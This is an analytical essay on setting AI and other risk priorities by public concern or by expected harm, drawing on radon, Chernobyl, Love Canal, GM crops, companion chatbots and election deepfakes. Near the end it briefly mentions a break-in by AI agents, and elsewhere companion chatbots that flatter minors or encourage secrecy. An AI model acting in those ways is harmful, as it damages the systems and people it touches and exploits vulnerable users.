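A little algebra makes the board's first recommendation more exact. Let H be the expected harm that a risk still causes each year, and x the money that everyone together spends on reducing it. Let t be the percentage by which H falls when x rises by 1%, which measures how tractable the risk is. One more dollar raises spending by a fraction 1/x, so it removes a fraction t/x of the remaining harm:

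harm averted by the next dollar = H × t / x

Priority therefore depends on the size of the risk (H), its tractability (t) and its neglect, which is greater when x is small. A ranking by size uses only H. Values still matter because somebody has to decide how to add up different harms in H, and some formulas give public concern its own weight.

Suppose that in one state smog kills 1,000 people a year, the state spends $500 million on it, and t is 0.1. Radon kills 200 people a year, the state spends $10 million on it, and t is 0.05. The next million dollars would prevent 0.2 deaths a year if spent on smog (1,000 × 0.1 ÷ 500) and one death a year if spent on radon (200 × 0.05 ÷ 10). Radon should get that million, although it kills a fifth as many people and is harder to reduce.

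Radon's advantage would not last. If t stays the same as spending grows, radon's next million will prevent only 0.2 deaths, the same as smog's, once radon's budget reaches about $46 million. At that point the two have equal priority for new money, even though smog's budget is still more than ten times radon's. A problem can therefore be the best use of the next dollar and still need only a small budget. This counts against a common reading of the board's advice, described by Bostrom in *Risk Perceptions*, that if radon is the greatest risk and the easiest to reduce, the government should spend at least as much on it as on Superfund.

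The formula can mislead if officials treat t as a constant. The first $100,000 may achieve nothing if a programme needs a laboratory before it can start. A problem may also be neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing that works, in which case x is small but t is close to zero.

Public concern can change t as well. Much of the harm from radon depends on what homeowners do, and Minard thought education might be the only useful approach while they remained indifferent. A worried homeowner is more likely to buy a test. A programme against a risk people already fear may therefore achieve more per dollar, because they cooperate with it.

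### Misuse and overreliance compared

Misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks already gets a lot of attention. It topped the Delphi panel's list of concerns, and large AI companies test new models for it before release. Overreliance on AI gets much less attention. It was missing from the 2026 polls, and probably far fewer people work on it.

The Delphi panel, like the EPA's staff, ranked residual risk. Its "business as usual" ratings assumed that existing safeguards would stay in place. If misuse ranked lower in a later survey, companies' testing might be the reason, and a company that moved its testers to other work could increase the risk again.

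The panel's second set of estimates, which assumed cost-effective mitigation, gives a rough idea of tractability. The chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by almost ten for racing between companies or states, although racing started with the lower chance. An official who ranked risks by how much could be avoided would therefore put racing just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, but the difference is far too small to rely on. The figures also don't show how much of either drop one more engineer would achieve.

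Suppose that 400 people work on misuse and 10 on overreliance, and that the remaining harm from misuse is 50 times as large. Misuse already has 40 times the staff, but if the two are equally tractable, one more person on misuse still averts about 1.25 times as much harm (50 ÷ 40) as one more on overreliance, so misuse comes first. If its remaining harm were only 30 times as large, overreliance would come first.

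Tractability could also reverse the order. Because so few people work on overreliance, there may be easy experiments that no one has done. For example, someone could test whether bookkeepers catch more errors when the software makes them enter their own answer before showing its suggestion. The 401st person working on misuse might mostly repeat tests colleagues have already run, or might find the one weakness they all missed. A funder can get some evidence of what an extra person would add by asking both teams what they would do with one.

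An official can't get the ratio of 50 or 30 from the Delphi panel's severity scores, which run only from 1 to 5. Dividing one score by another would make misuse look at most five times as bad as overreliance. Since 40 times as many people already work on misuse, overreliance would then get priority almost automatically.

The calculation also assumes that the next person could do either job. A new graduate might be able to, but a biologist who knows how pathogens spread would probably be little help in studying how bookkeepers check their work, so moving her would weaken the work on misuse and add little to the work on overreliance.

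## Arguments for following public concern

Officials could have reasons to follow public concern even if they knew exactly how much harm each additional dollar would prevent. People who bear a risk may have a right to a say in it. Their worries may reflect values that an expected-harm calculation leaves out, or point to facts that specialists have missed. Ignoring those worries may also cause so much distrust that the policy fails. Each of these reasons could justify requiring officials to fund risks in the order the public ranks them, or only requiring them to listen, investigate and explain themselves while still making the decision.

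### Consent

A surgeon knows far better than her patient how dangerous an operation is, but she still needs the patient's permission. The consent argument applies the same principle to AI:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a say in it.
2. AI companies, and the governments that permit their work, impose serious risks on the public.
3. A concern ranking expresses what the public would say.
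4. Companies and governments should therefore set priorities by the concern ranking.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Marta, the bookkeeper, can refuse to use a chatbot, but she can't stop criminals from using one against her bank. In Premise 1, a "say" has to mean something collective, such as a vote or a public inquiry. If every exposed person had to agree, a single objector could stop any new technology and most car journeys.

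Premise 3 is the weak one, because people's level of worry doesn't show whether they consent. A patient may dread an operation and still consent to it. A woman whose medical records were sold to an AI company may not be worried, because nobody told her. Consent is also a yes-or-no answer about a single imposition, so it doesn't rank several. If 100 people reject all six AI risks, officials learn that nobody has consented, but not which risk to reduce first.

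Surveys also leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and an engineered pathogen would spread beyond their border. Their worries are a poor guide to other people's, since Americans were unusually pessimistic about AI in the Public First poll. Polls of adults omit children, and no poll can reach people who aren't born yet, although they would live longest under a permanent concentration of power.

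Defenders can reply that elections also leave out foreigners and future people, yet hardly anyone concludes that ministers should ignore voters. Governments could survey more countries and appoint someone to speak for future generations, and experts have no better claim to represent either group. This is a good reply, but it only defends the public's right to a say. Asking people "How concerned are you?" doesn't obtain their consent, because it neither describes a proposal nor lets them refuse it.

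### Values

Even a simple count of deaths depends on somebody's values. In *The Psychology of risk*, Slovic gives the example of coal mines, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee. Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and two die. Later, 500 miners with better machines dig the same amount, and an average of 1.1 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.1, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.2. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal might reasonably look at deaths per ton, and a union leader at deaths per miner.

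Counting all deaths equally is a value judgement, as Slovic points out. So is measuring lost life expectancy, which counts the death of a 20-year-old who would have lived to 80 as six times as bad as the death of a 70-year-old with ten years left. It is also a value judgement to give the same weight to people who chose a hazard and profited from it as to people who did neither.

The values argument starts from this point. Ranking risks takes value judgements as well as facts, and experts have no special authority over values. Lay people who judge a risk consider whether it is fair, whether anyone chose or controls it, whether it could cause a catastrophe and what it would do to future generations. Death counts leave most of this out, so priorities should follow lay judgement. (The interest in future generations also partly answers the complaint that surveys omit them, because some respondents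 have them in mind.)

Suppose two AI systems each cost 1,000 people $10,000 apiece. In one case the losers are traders who bought the system hoping to get rich, and in the other they are clerks whose employer bought it. Many people would think the clerks had the stronger claim to protection, but an official who looked only at expected harm would treat the two cases the same.

A ranking of public concerns mixes values with factual mistakes. Someone might rank job loss first because they think layoffs are unfair, or because they wrongly believe that half the jobs in their town will vanish next year. Officials have reason to respect the view about fairness but not the mistake, and they can't tell from the ranking which one led to it.

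His values may not be stable either. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reversed people's preferences by rewording a choice. In the best known, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people take the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people chose the gamble, although the expected number of deaths was 400 in every case. People can also hold contradictory values, such as strongly wanting to avoid catastrophes while knowing that a plane crash with 500 deaths moves them no more than one with 300. Slovic and colleagues expect such problems to be worst for new and unfamiliar consequences, which would include many of AI's.

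But experts also have to choose a wording and a measure, and their judgements, too, reflect more than knowledge. Slovic reports that female members of the British Toxicological Society were far more likely than their male colleagues to judge risks to society as moderate or high. Ignorance of toxicology can't explain that difference. Male and female AI experts disagreed about AI's effects in much the same way. If neither experts nor the public have perfectly steady values, the public's values have the better claim to guide priorities in a democracy. Officials could take their facts from experts and ask the public, more than once and in different words, how much different kinds of harm should count. Public concern would then influence priorities, but the public's ranking of risks wouldn't determine them by itself.

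### Whose values the public expresses

"The public's values" may also be the values of several groups that want different kinds of society. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form views of a risk that reflect and reinforce their idea of how society should work. Egalitarians, who tend to blame industry for inequality, readily believe that industry is dangerous, while people who prize individual freedom and markets are more inclined to think it safe. Their article, *Fear of Democracy*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, replied to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who attributes much public fear to error and wants experts to have more power over regulation.

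In a 2017 experiment by Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants had to work out what a small table of results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, liberals did well if the right answer was that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives did well if the right answer was that it had increased crime. Skill with numbers helped much less when the right answer was unwelcome. Better education alone may therefore not bring people to agree about a risk that already divides them.

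Research on cultural cognition supports the values argument in one respect. Kahan (2005) argues in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but they have no special competence to say what vision of society the law should express. If people fear concentrated AI power because they believe in equality, an expert who lowers the estimated probability has not fully addressed their fear. Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing value-based perceptions of risk as errors of reasoning.

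Kahan also thought the theory could count against following the public. A liberal state is supposed to avoid endorsing one group's way of life over another's. Some people, he argues, want strict drug laws more because the laws mark drug users as deviant than because they fear for public health. A government that followed their concern would be taking sides in a cultural conflict, so the concern could be rational and still unjust. Cost-benefit analysis could be useful here because it lets a government regulate without announcing whose vision of society has won. Kahan described himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether this was a good enough defence of cost-benefit analysis.

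Governments can ask what people would want if they believed the facts. Suppose a group wants to ban a hiring program because they think it rejects qualified women, and careful tests show that it doesn't. If the tests persuade them and they drop the demand, refusing the ban doesn't go against their values, and the government can honour those values by testing the program every year. If they still want the ban, they must have another reason, such as a belief that people should be judged by people, which they can state and defend to those who disagree. Kahan and Slovic conceded that democracy doesn't require respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

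For now, this may be less of a problem for AI than for guns. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to human control and to protecting workers, so a government could act on either without obviously taking a side. But party is only a rough stand-in for worldview, and the parties already disagreed about whether AI was advancing too fast. The agreement also may not last, since global warming wasn't especially divisive in the early 1990s either.

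### Knowledge

People affected by AI sometimes know things that specialists don't. They often first express this knowledge as worries or complaints, so officials who ignore those may miss it.

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists and political leaders at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently expected the ban to last about three weeks. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions in 1992, when Wynne published *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, his study of the farmers.

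The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Grass took it up through the roots, lambs ate the grass, and the caesium returned to the soil, where the grass took it up again.

The farmers knew other things that the scientists had overlooked. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of it that, in one farmer's words, it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep in on test plots spread with a mineral called bentonite, to see whether it would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the experiments for that reason.

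Many of the farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. The scientists said the readings clearly pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right that some of the contamination was old, but those who ruled out Chernobyl were wrong.

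The farmers did not discover the mistake about the soil either. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about it and warned the government, which ignored them. Part of the failure was therefore that officials had listened to the wrong experts.

A sceptic can accept the farmers' story and still deny that it supports ranking risks by public concern. The farmers were specialists without formal qualifications, who knew about sheep from a lifetime of keeping them. A national poll in the summer of 1986 would probably have recorded plenty of fear of radiation and nothing about valley grass. The farmers' concern was useful because of the reasons behind it, which a ranking leaves out.

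A ranking could still show officials where to go and ask. How often they would find something depends on how many worries are well founded. Suppose that 5% of the suspected harms from a technology are real ones that experts have missed. Affected people raise the alarm about 80% of these, and also about 20% of the suspected harms that turn out to be nothing. The chance that an alarm is justified is then

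(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

After the alarm, the harm is more than three times as likely to be real, which is a good reason to send an inspector. But about five out of six alarms would be false, so it would be a mistake to fund a response to every one before the inspector reports.

### Companion chatbots and children

Companion chatbots, which developers design to act as friends, partners or confidants, are a good test of the knowledge argument for AI. If the argument is right, alarm among ordinary people should have come before expert attention. The main events were these:

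| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Researchers describe emotional dependence among users of the chatbot Replika |
| February 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority acts against Replika, citing risks to minors |
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI |
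| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
| September 2026 | California passes further laws to protect children |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI, and New York restricts companion chatbots for under-18s |

Some specialists were concerned well before the lawsuits made the subject famous. But Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (first row) had studied posts about Replika that its users wrote in an online forum. Users described the problem first, and most of the public heard about it only after children had died.

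Experts who study AI risk in general seem to have been slower. The closest item on the Delphi panel's list was overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. Even in autumn 2025, after both lawsuits, the panel ranked it near the bottom by severity, though much higher by concern. The low severity ranking is partly due to the panel's five-level scale, on which a harm that kills a few dozen children reaches only the middle level. But none of the 2026 polls described earlier asked about children and companion chatbots, so a government that relied on their rankings would have missed the issue.

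Legislators have noticed the risks that chatbots pose to children. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June that states were filling a gap left by Congress. When California's governor signed the state's laws in September, Adam Raine's mother was there with a photograph of her son, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The measures include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Developers must also assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they did to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

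New York went further. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from 1 January a companion chatbot may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is a real person with emotions, flatter them, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state's attorney general can sue developers who break the rules, and penalties include shutting the chatbot down. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to distinguish ordinary friendly conversation from a violation.

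A single case can reveal how a harm happens, just as a doctor who sees one strange reaction to a drug has reason to check her other patients. A sceptic who saw an availability cascade here would be right that a photograph of a dead boy, however memorable, doesn't show how many children are at risk. The deaths were a strong reason to investigate at once, but much weaker evidence about how high the problem should rank or whether a ban on flattery would help.

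### Trust and resistance

Officials might also follow public concern to avoid the resistance that ignoring it can cause. People who feel overruled may trust the government less, and may then sue, boycott or refuse to cooperate. If the harm from this resistance would outweigh the benefits of the better policy, officials should give way even when they are sure the public is wrong.

Genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain are the usual example. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheap and labelled as GM, and it sold well. That year, American GM soya also began arriving mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. The government had just admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. By 1999 opposition was so strong that the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients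 from their own-brand products.

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?*, which drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, so the organisers also recruited 77 others to discuss the subject in small groups. This second group's doubts generally hardened as they learned more, although they also came to see more possible benefits. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Three weeks later Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned plans to grow it in Britain and blamed the conditions.

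The contrast between the purée and the soya suggests that people objected less to the technology than to having no choice. But the purée also disappeared from the shops in 1999, so labelling wasn't enough to keep it on sale once opinion had turned. We can't tell how much of the resistance was a reaction to officials overriding people and how much to the beef scandal or the newspapers.

Acting on this argument would unfairly reward whoever can cause the most trouble. A well-organised suburb would get more protection than a poor district that has given up complaining. Following public concern can also destroy trust, for example if a government spends its money on the most feared risk and a neglected one causes a disaster.

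Officials may be able to keep people's trust without obeying them. The Cumbrian farmers were angry mostly about false certainty and secrecy. When Wynne's team asked why they doubted the evidence that cleared Sellafield, many talked about the 1957 fire, which the authorities had covered up. Scientists later made confident forecasts about Chernobyl and didn't admit their mistakes. Admitting what they didn't know would have done them little harm. One farmers' representative said there might be hope for the future when a scientist says he doesn't know.

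Losing public trust could be especially damaging to AI policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a national US survey from 2023 and found that support for regulating AI was higher among people who trusted the government more and lower among people who trusted AI companies more. If trust in government increases support for regulation, a government that ignores people's worries about jobs could lose their support for rules to prevent loss of control of AI. However, a survey taken at a single time can't show whether trust has this effect.

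A small event can also have large costs if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules with cyanide, which killed seven people. It led to more than 125,000 printed news stories and cost the manufacturer over a billion dollars. An analyst who valued each life at $10 million would have put the harm at $70 million. Slovic concludes that preventing such events may deserve more money than a cost-benefit analysis would suggest. AI looks like a technology where this could happen, but general measures of public concern barely changed after the break-in at Hugging Face, which had many of the features that might provoke such a reaction.

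The closest parallel in AI to the GM revolt may be local opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI runs on. This opposition reached the 2026 midterm campaigns. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre after residents objected, especially to the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city's control, with a cooling system that needed much less water.

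Opposition to data centres resembles British shoppers' rejection of GM food in some ways. Neighbours bear the noise, the water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the benefits go elsewhere, and developers have sometimes kept their plans secret until late. But a town that refuses a data centre to save water isn't ranking AI risks. Many who vote against it probably use chatbots, whereas British shoppers were refusing the GM food itself. Data-centre opposition therefore shows that communities can obstruct the AI industry, but it is weak evidence that governments provoke resistance by ignoring worries about job loss or loss of control.

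Researchers could compare towns where developers published their plans early with towns where they didn't. If early disclosure reduced opposition to similar projects, that would support the idea that people mainly want to be heard. Researchers would have to account for developers being more open in towns where they already expect support.

### A mandate or a hearing

The knowledge argument supports only listening to the public's concerns. Once officials have investigated a concern and found nothing, it gives them no further reason to act. The trust argument also supports listening, and sometimes making concessions, but how much to concede depends on how damaging public resistance would be. It gives officials no reason to respond to concern about a risk that few people would protest about, however worried they are.

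When a particular group faces a specific imposition, the consent argument can support giving that group more than a hearing. The people of Tucson had something close to a veto, because their council could refuse the proposal they faced. But that power covered only one project, and it doesn't settle whether a national government should spend its next million on misuse or on job loss.

The values argument comes closest to supporting a mandate. If experts and the public agreed on the facts and disagreed only about how bad each harm would be, experts would have no obvious right to overrule the public. To justify a mandate, a survey would also have to cover the people at risk, ask them which risk to act on first, and give the same top risk under every reasonable way of counting the answers. None of the AI polls described so far meets all these conditions. Until one does, the values argument doesn't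 support a mandate, but it does support giving public concern some weight rather than only a hearing.

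## Arguments for overriding public concern

If officials give public concern any weight, some money will go to risks where it prevents less harm. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that Americans were already dying because money was spent this way. Sunstein made much the same case in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). Both wanted decisions to depend more on specialists' judgment and less on public alarm, and thought this would make the public safer.

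### Why following fear might cost lives

The argument begins with the fact that a government that spends a million dollars on one risk can't spend it on another. Zubler (1994), reviewing Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, repeats its example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. An extra $9.3 million of cleaning raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate soil or were likely to, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

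The next premise is that public concern departs from expected harm in predictable ways. Dread and ease of recall are two causes. Sunstein adds that very frightened people stop paying attention to probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people who read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in water would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large than to remove the smaller one. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a 100% chance.

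The results of these experiments are harder to attribute to people's values than most evidence about lay judgement, because someone who cares about fairness or consent still has a reason to pay more to avoid a cancer that is ten times as likely.

The argument also assumes that governments act on these fears. Breyer described a circle in which people overestimate a danger and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Regulators then have to set limits for chemicals whose long-term effects nobody knows, so they rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. As a result, the public trusts regulators less and asks for stricter laws.

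According to Breyer's figures, a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each life saved. At the cabin-fire price, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 people, although there are fewer passengers than that to save. One set of sewage rules would have saved one life every five years but caused ten cancer deaths in that time by encouraging people to burn the waste.

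Even if all of this is right, officials would save lives by overriding the public only if they then chose better themselves.

### The estimate of 60,000 lives a year

The best-known estimate of the losses from poor targeting comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They and several colleagues collected published figures on 587 ways of saving lives, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs 1995) gives the median cost of saving one year of life as $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

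Tengs and Graham had national figures for 185 life-saving measures, and they asked experts how widely each was used. They then added up the current spending and calculated what the same money would achieve if it went to the most cost-effective measures first. In a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, Tengs put the spending at $21.4 billion a year, which saved 592,000 years of life. The reallocated money would have saved 1,230,000. For example, moving $45,000 a year from radiation controls at phosphorus plants to sickle-cell screening for black newborns would add 192 years of life. The whole reallocation would save about 60,200 more lives a year, and Graham called the failure to make it "statistical murder".

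Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, reexamined the studies behind these numbers and found that the government had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused. At least 59 measures that no agency required must therefore have been counted as costing somebody money. The calculation could then move that money to better uses, even though it had never been spent.

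Tengs answered that experts she had consulted said some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. She defended the research again in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). Heinzerling doubted that a firm would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complained in her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) that Tengs still hadn't said which measures the study had counted as in use. Without that list, outsiders can't tell how much of the 60,200 is an artefact.

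The two also disagreed about how to count benefits. The study left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, and it discounted future years of life by 5% a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last year she gains counts as 1/1.05⁴², or about an eighth of a year. Toxin controls mostly prevent cancers that appear decades later, so discounting reduces their estimated benefits more than those of seat belts. Tengs argued that without discounting a government would never spend anything, since it could always invest the money and save more people later. Heinzerling replied that nobody can go back later and prevent the exposures that cause cancer.

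The argument about public concern depends most on where the extra lives would come from. Over half of the gain was in medicine, and only about 5% was in toxin control, where public fear probably has the most influence. When a doctor fails to advise a pregnant patient to give up smoking, fear of chemicals isn't the reason. The 5% may understate the waste in toxin control, because a life that a doctor saves with money taken from a pollution rule could count under medicine. But Tengs also reallocated money among 139 government regulations alone, which would save 117,000 more years of life, less than a fifth of the full gain.

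The rules that regulators never adopted also count against Breyer's vicious circle. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the larger study were toxin controls, and regulators adopted none of those nine. Agencies had rejected many toxin controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that Americans could save more lives for the same money, but weak evidence that public fear stops them from doing so.

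### How a fear can grow without new evidence

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how millions of people could come to share the same mistaken fear. A cascade usually starts with a memorable event, after which a few people say that something is dangerous. Others know little about it and reasonably take their word. Still others have doubts but keep quiet, because voicing them looks callous when children may be ill. As people hear more worry and less disagreement, the danger comes to mind more easily and so seems more likely to the next person. Eventually politicians act, partly to avoid looking indifferent.

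Public concern can spread on little evidence. Suppose a site is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each neighbour has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. The first two neighbours both say it is dangerous. The third has a clue that it is safe, but she goes along with them because two clues outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from her agreement, so he does the same, and so does everyone after him. If the site is safe, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two were both wrong. A hundred people could then agree because of two people's mistakes, even though none of them reasoned badly.

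Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe a broader process in which news of an accident passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each of them drops some of the information, interprets the rest, attaches values to it, discusses it with people they trust and decides what to do. Their reactions then have further effects. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest stages of running one.

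Kasperson and colleagues reject the distinction between a true risk and the public's distorted view of it. They point out that a standard risk analysis leaves out many of the harms caused by an accident such as Three Mile Island. Their theory therefore supports Breyer's argument less than it first appears to.

### The dispute over Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there, covered it with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and about 200 houses were then built there. After heavy rain in 1976, chemicals began to surface. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the EPA said were no threat.

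In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read about the Love Canal chemical dump in the local paper, began going door to door to organise protests. That August New York State declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families, while its governor was fighting a close election. In May 1980 newspapers reported that a study had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and later that year Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up hazardous waste sites. Congress had given the programme $13.6 billion by 1994.

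Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had shown the site to be a significant risk to anyone, and that the government could have saved far more lives by spending the money on improving diets and reducing smoking.

Later studies are less reassuring. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people and found no difference in overall death rates. But *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) pointed out that deaths from heart attacks and from external causes such as car accidents were higher than expected. It also noted that nobody had measured exposure before 1978 and that the residents were still fairly young when the study ended. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found significantly more premature births among women living there before the relocation.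 It also found more birth defects than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, though that could have been chance.

Evidence from other sites also supports the parents. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births within two kilometres of a Superfund site with births two to five kilometres away, before and after the clean-up. Living near a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of congenital anomalies. If 30 in every 1,000 babies would otherwise have had an anomaly, that is six to eight more per 1,000.

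Superfund may still have been a poor use of $13.6 billion. Much of what frightened people at Love Canal was wrong, including the chromosome study, and the episode still looks like a cascade. But a fear that spreads through a cascade can be partly right. An official who overrode the residents in 1980 because the evidence of harm was poor would have left pregnant women living beside the dump.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

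Election deepfakes are a better test for AI because the feared harm was tied to a specific time. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected realistic fake videos and recordings to mislead voters on a large scale. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Impersonation by AI was also the public's top worry in the American survey that autumn.

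Legislators responded with laws on election deepfakes. Texas banned some of them in 2019, and by November 2024 about twenty American states had laws on them. California passed more in September 2024, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of one of those laws on free-speech grounds.

Researchers then found fewer deepfakes than people had feared:

| Who counted | What they found |
|---|---|
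| Alan Turing Institute | 27 viral AI-generated items in the British, French and EU elections |
| News Literacy Project | 6% of nearly 1,000 false claims about the US election involved generative AI |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | 215 cases of deepfake disinformation in 50 countries |
| Meta | AI content was under 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms |

The top two counts come from PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) and the others from CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. They measure how many fakes people found rather than how much harm the fakes did, and one fake on the eve of a close vote could matter more than a hundred others. But the Abundance Institute's *Part V* tracked more than 46,000 articles and found no widespread effect on voters' views or behaviour,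 even though coverage of AI had risen all year.

Precautions may have helped. Poynter (2024) reports that TikTok automatically labelled some AI content and that OpenAI banned the use of its tools for campaigning and blocked images of real people. The low count across 50 countries suggests that American state laws weren't the main reason, but company rules that applied almost everywhere could have been.

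For the Knight Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half weren't deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. If so, stricter controls on AI would have prevented little deception, because the same people would have used ordinary editing software. This is fairly good evidence that the precautions did not avert a disaster, though the sample excludes fakes that companies blocked.

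The laws could still have been reasonable when legislators passed them, since nobody knew how much effect fakes would have in 2024. PetaPixel attributes their small effect largely to a lack of realism. AI images and voices have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 result is a poor basis for predicting the next election.

Concern did far exceed measured harm, as Breyer and Sunstein would have predicted. But the World Economic Forum's ranking, which came from a survey of specialists and leaders, is a problem for their argument, because a government that had used it instead of the public's ranking would still have put false information first. Nor could the government have learned from either ranking which kind of deepfake was most common. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that about 90% were sexual images or videos made without the consent of the people in them. An official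 with a fixed budget for deepfakes might therefore have done more good by helping those people than by guarding elections.

### Risks that people fail to picture

People can also worry too little. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that people who ignore probability may treat a risk as nonexistent even when it is quite likely to harm them over a lifetime. Kasperson and colleagues give radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. In such cases, overriding the public means spending more on a risk than the public has asked for.

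As of late 2026, loss of control is no longer an obvious case for overriding public concern. It used to be one because it had never happened on any serious scale and most people knew it only from films. Most Americans now rate human control of AI as highly important, and since July they have had a real break-in by AI agents to consider.

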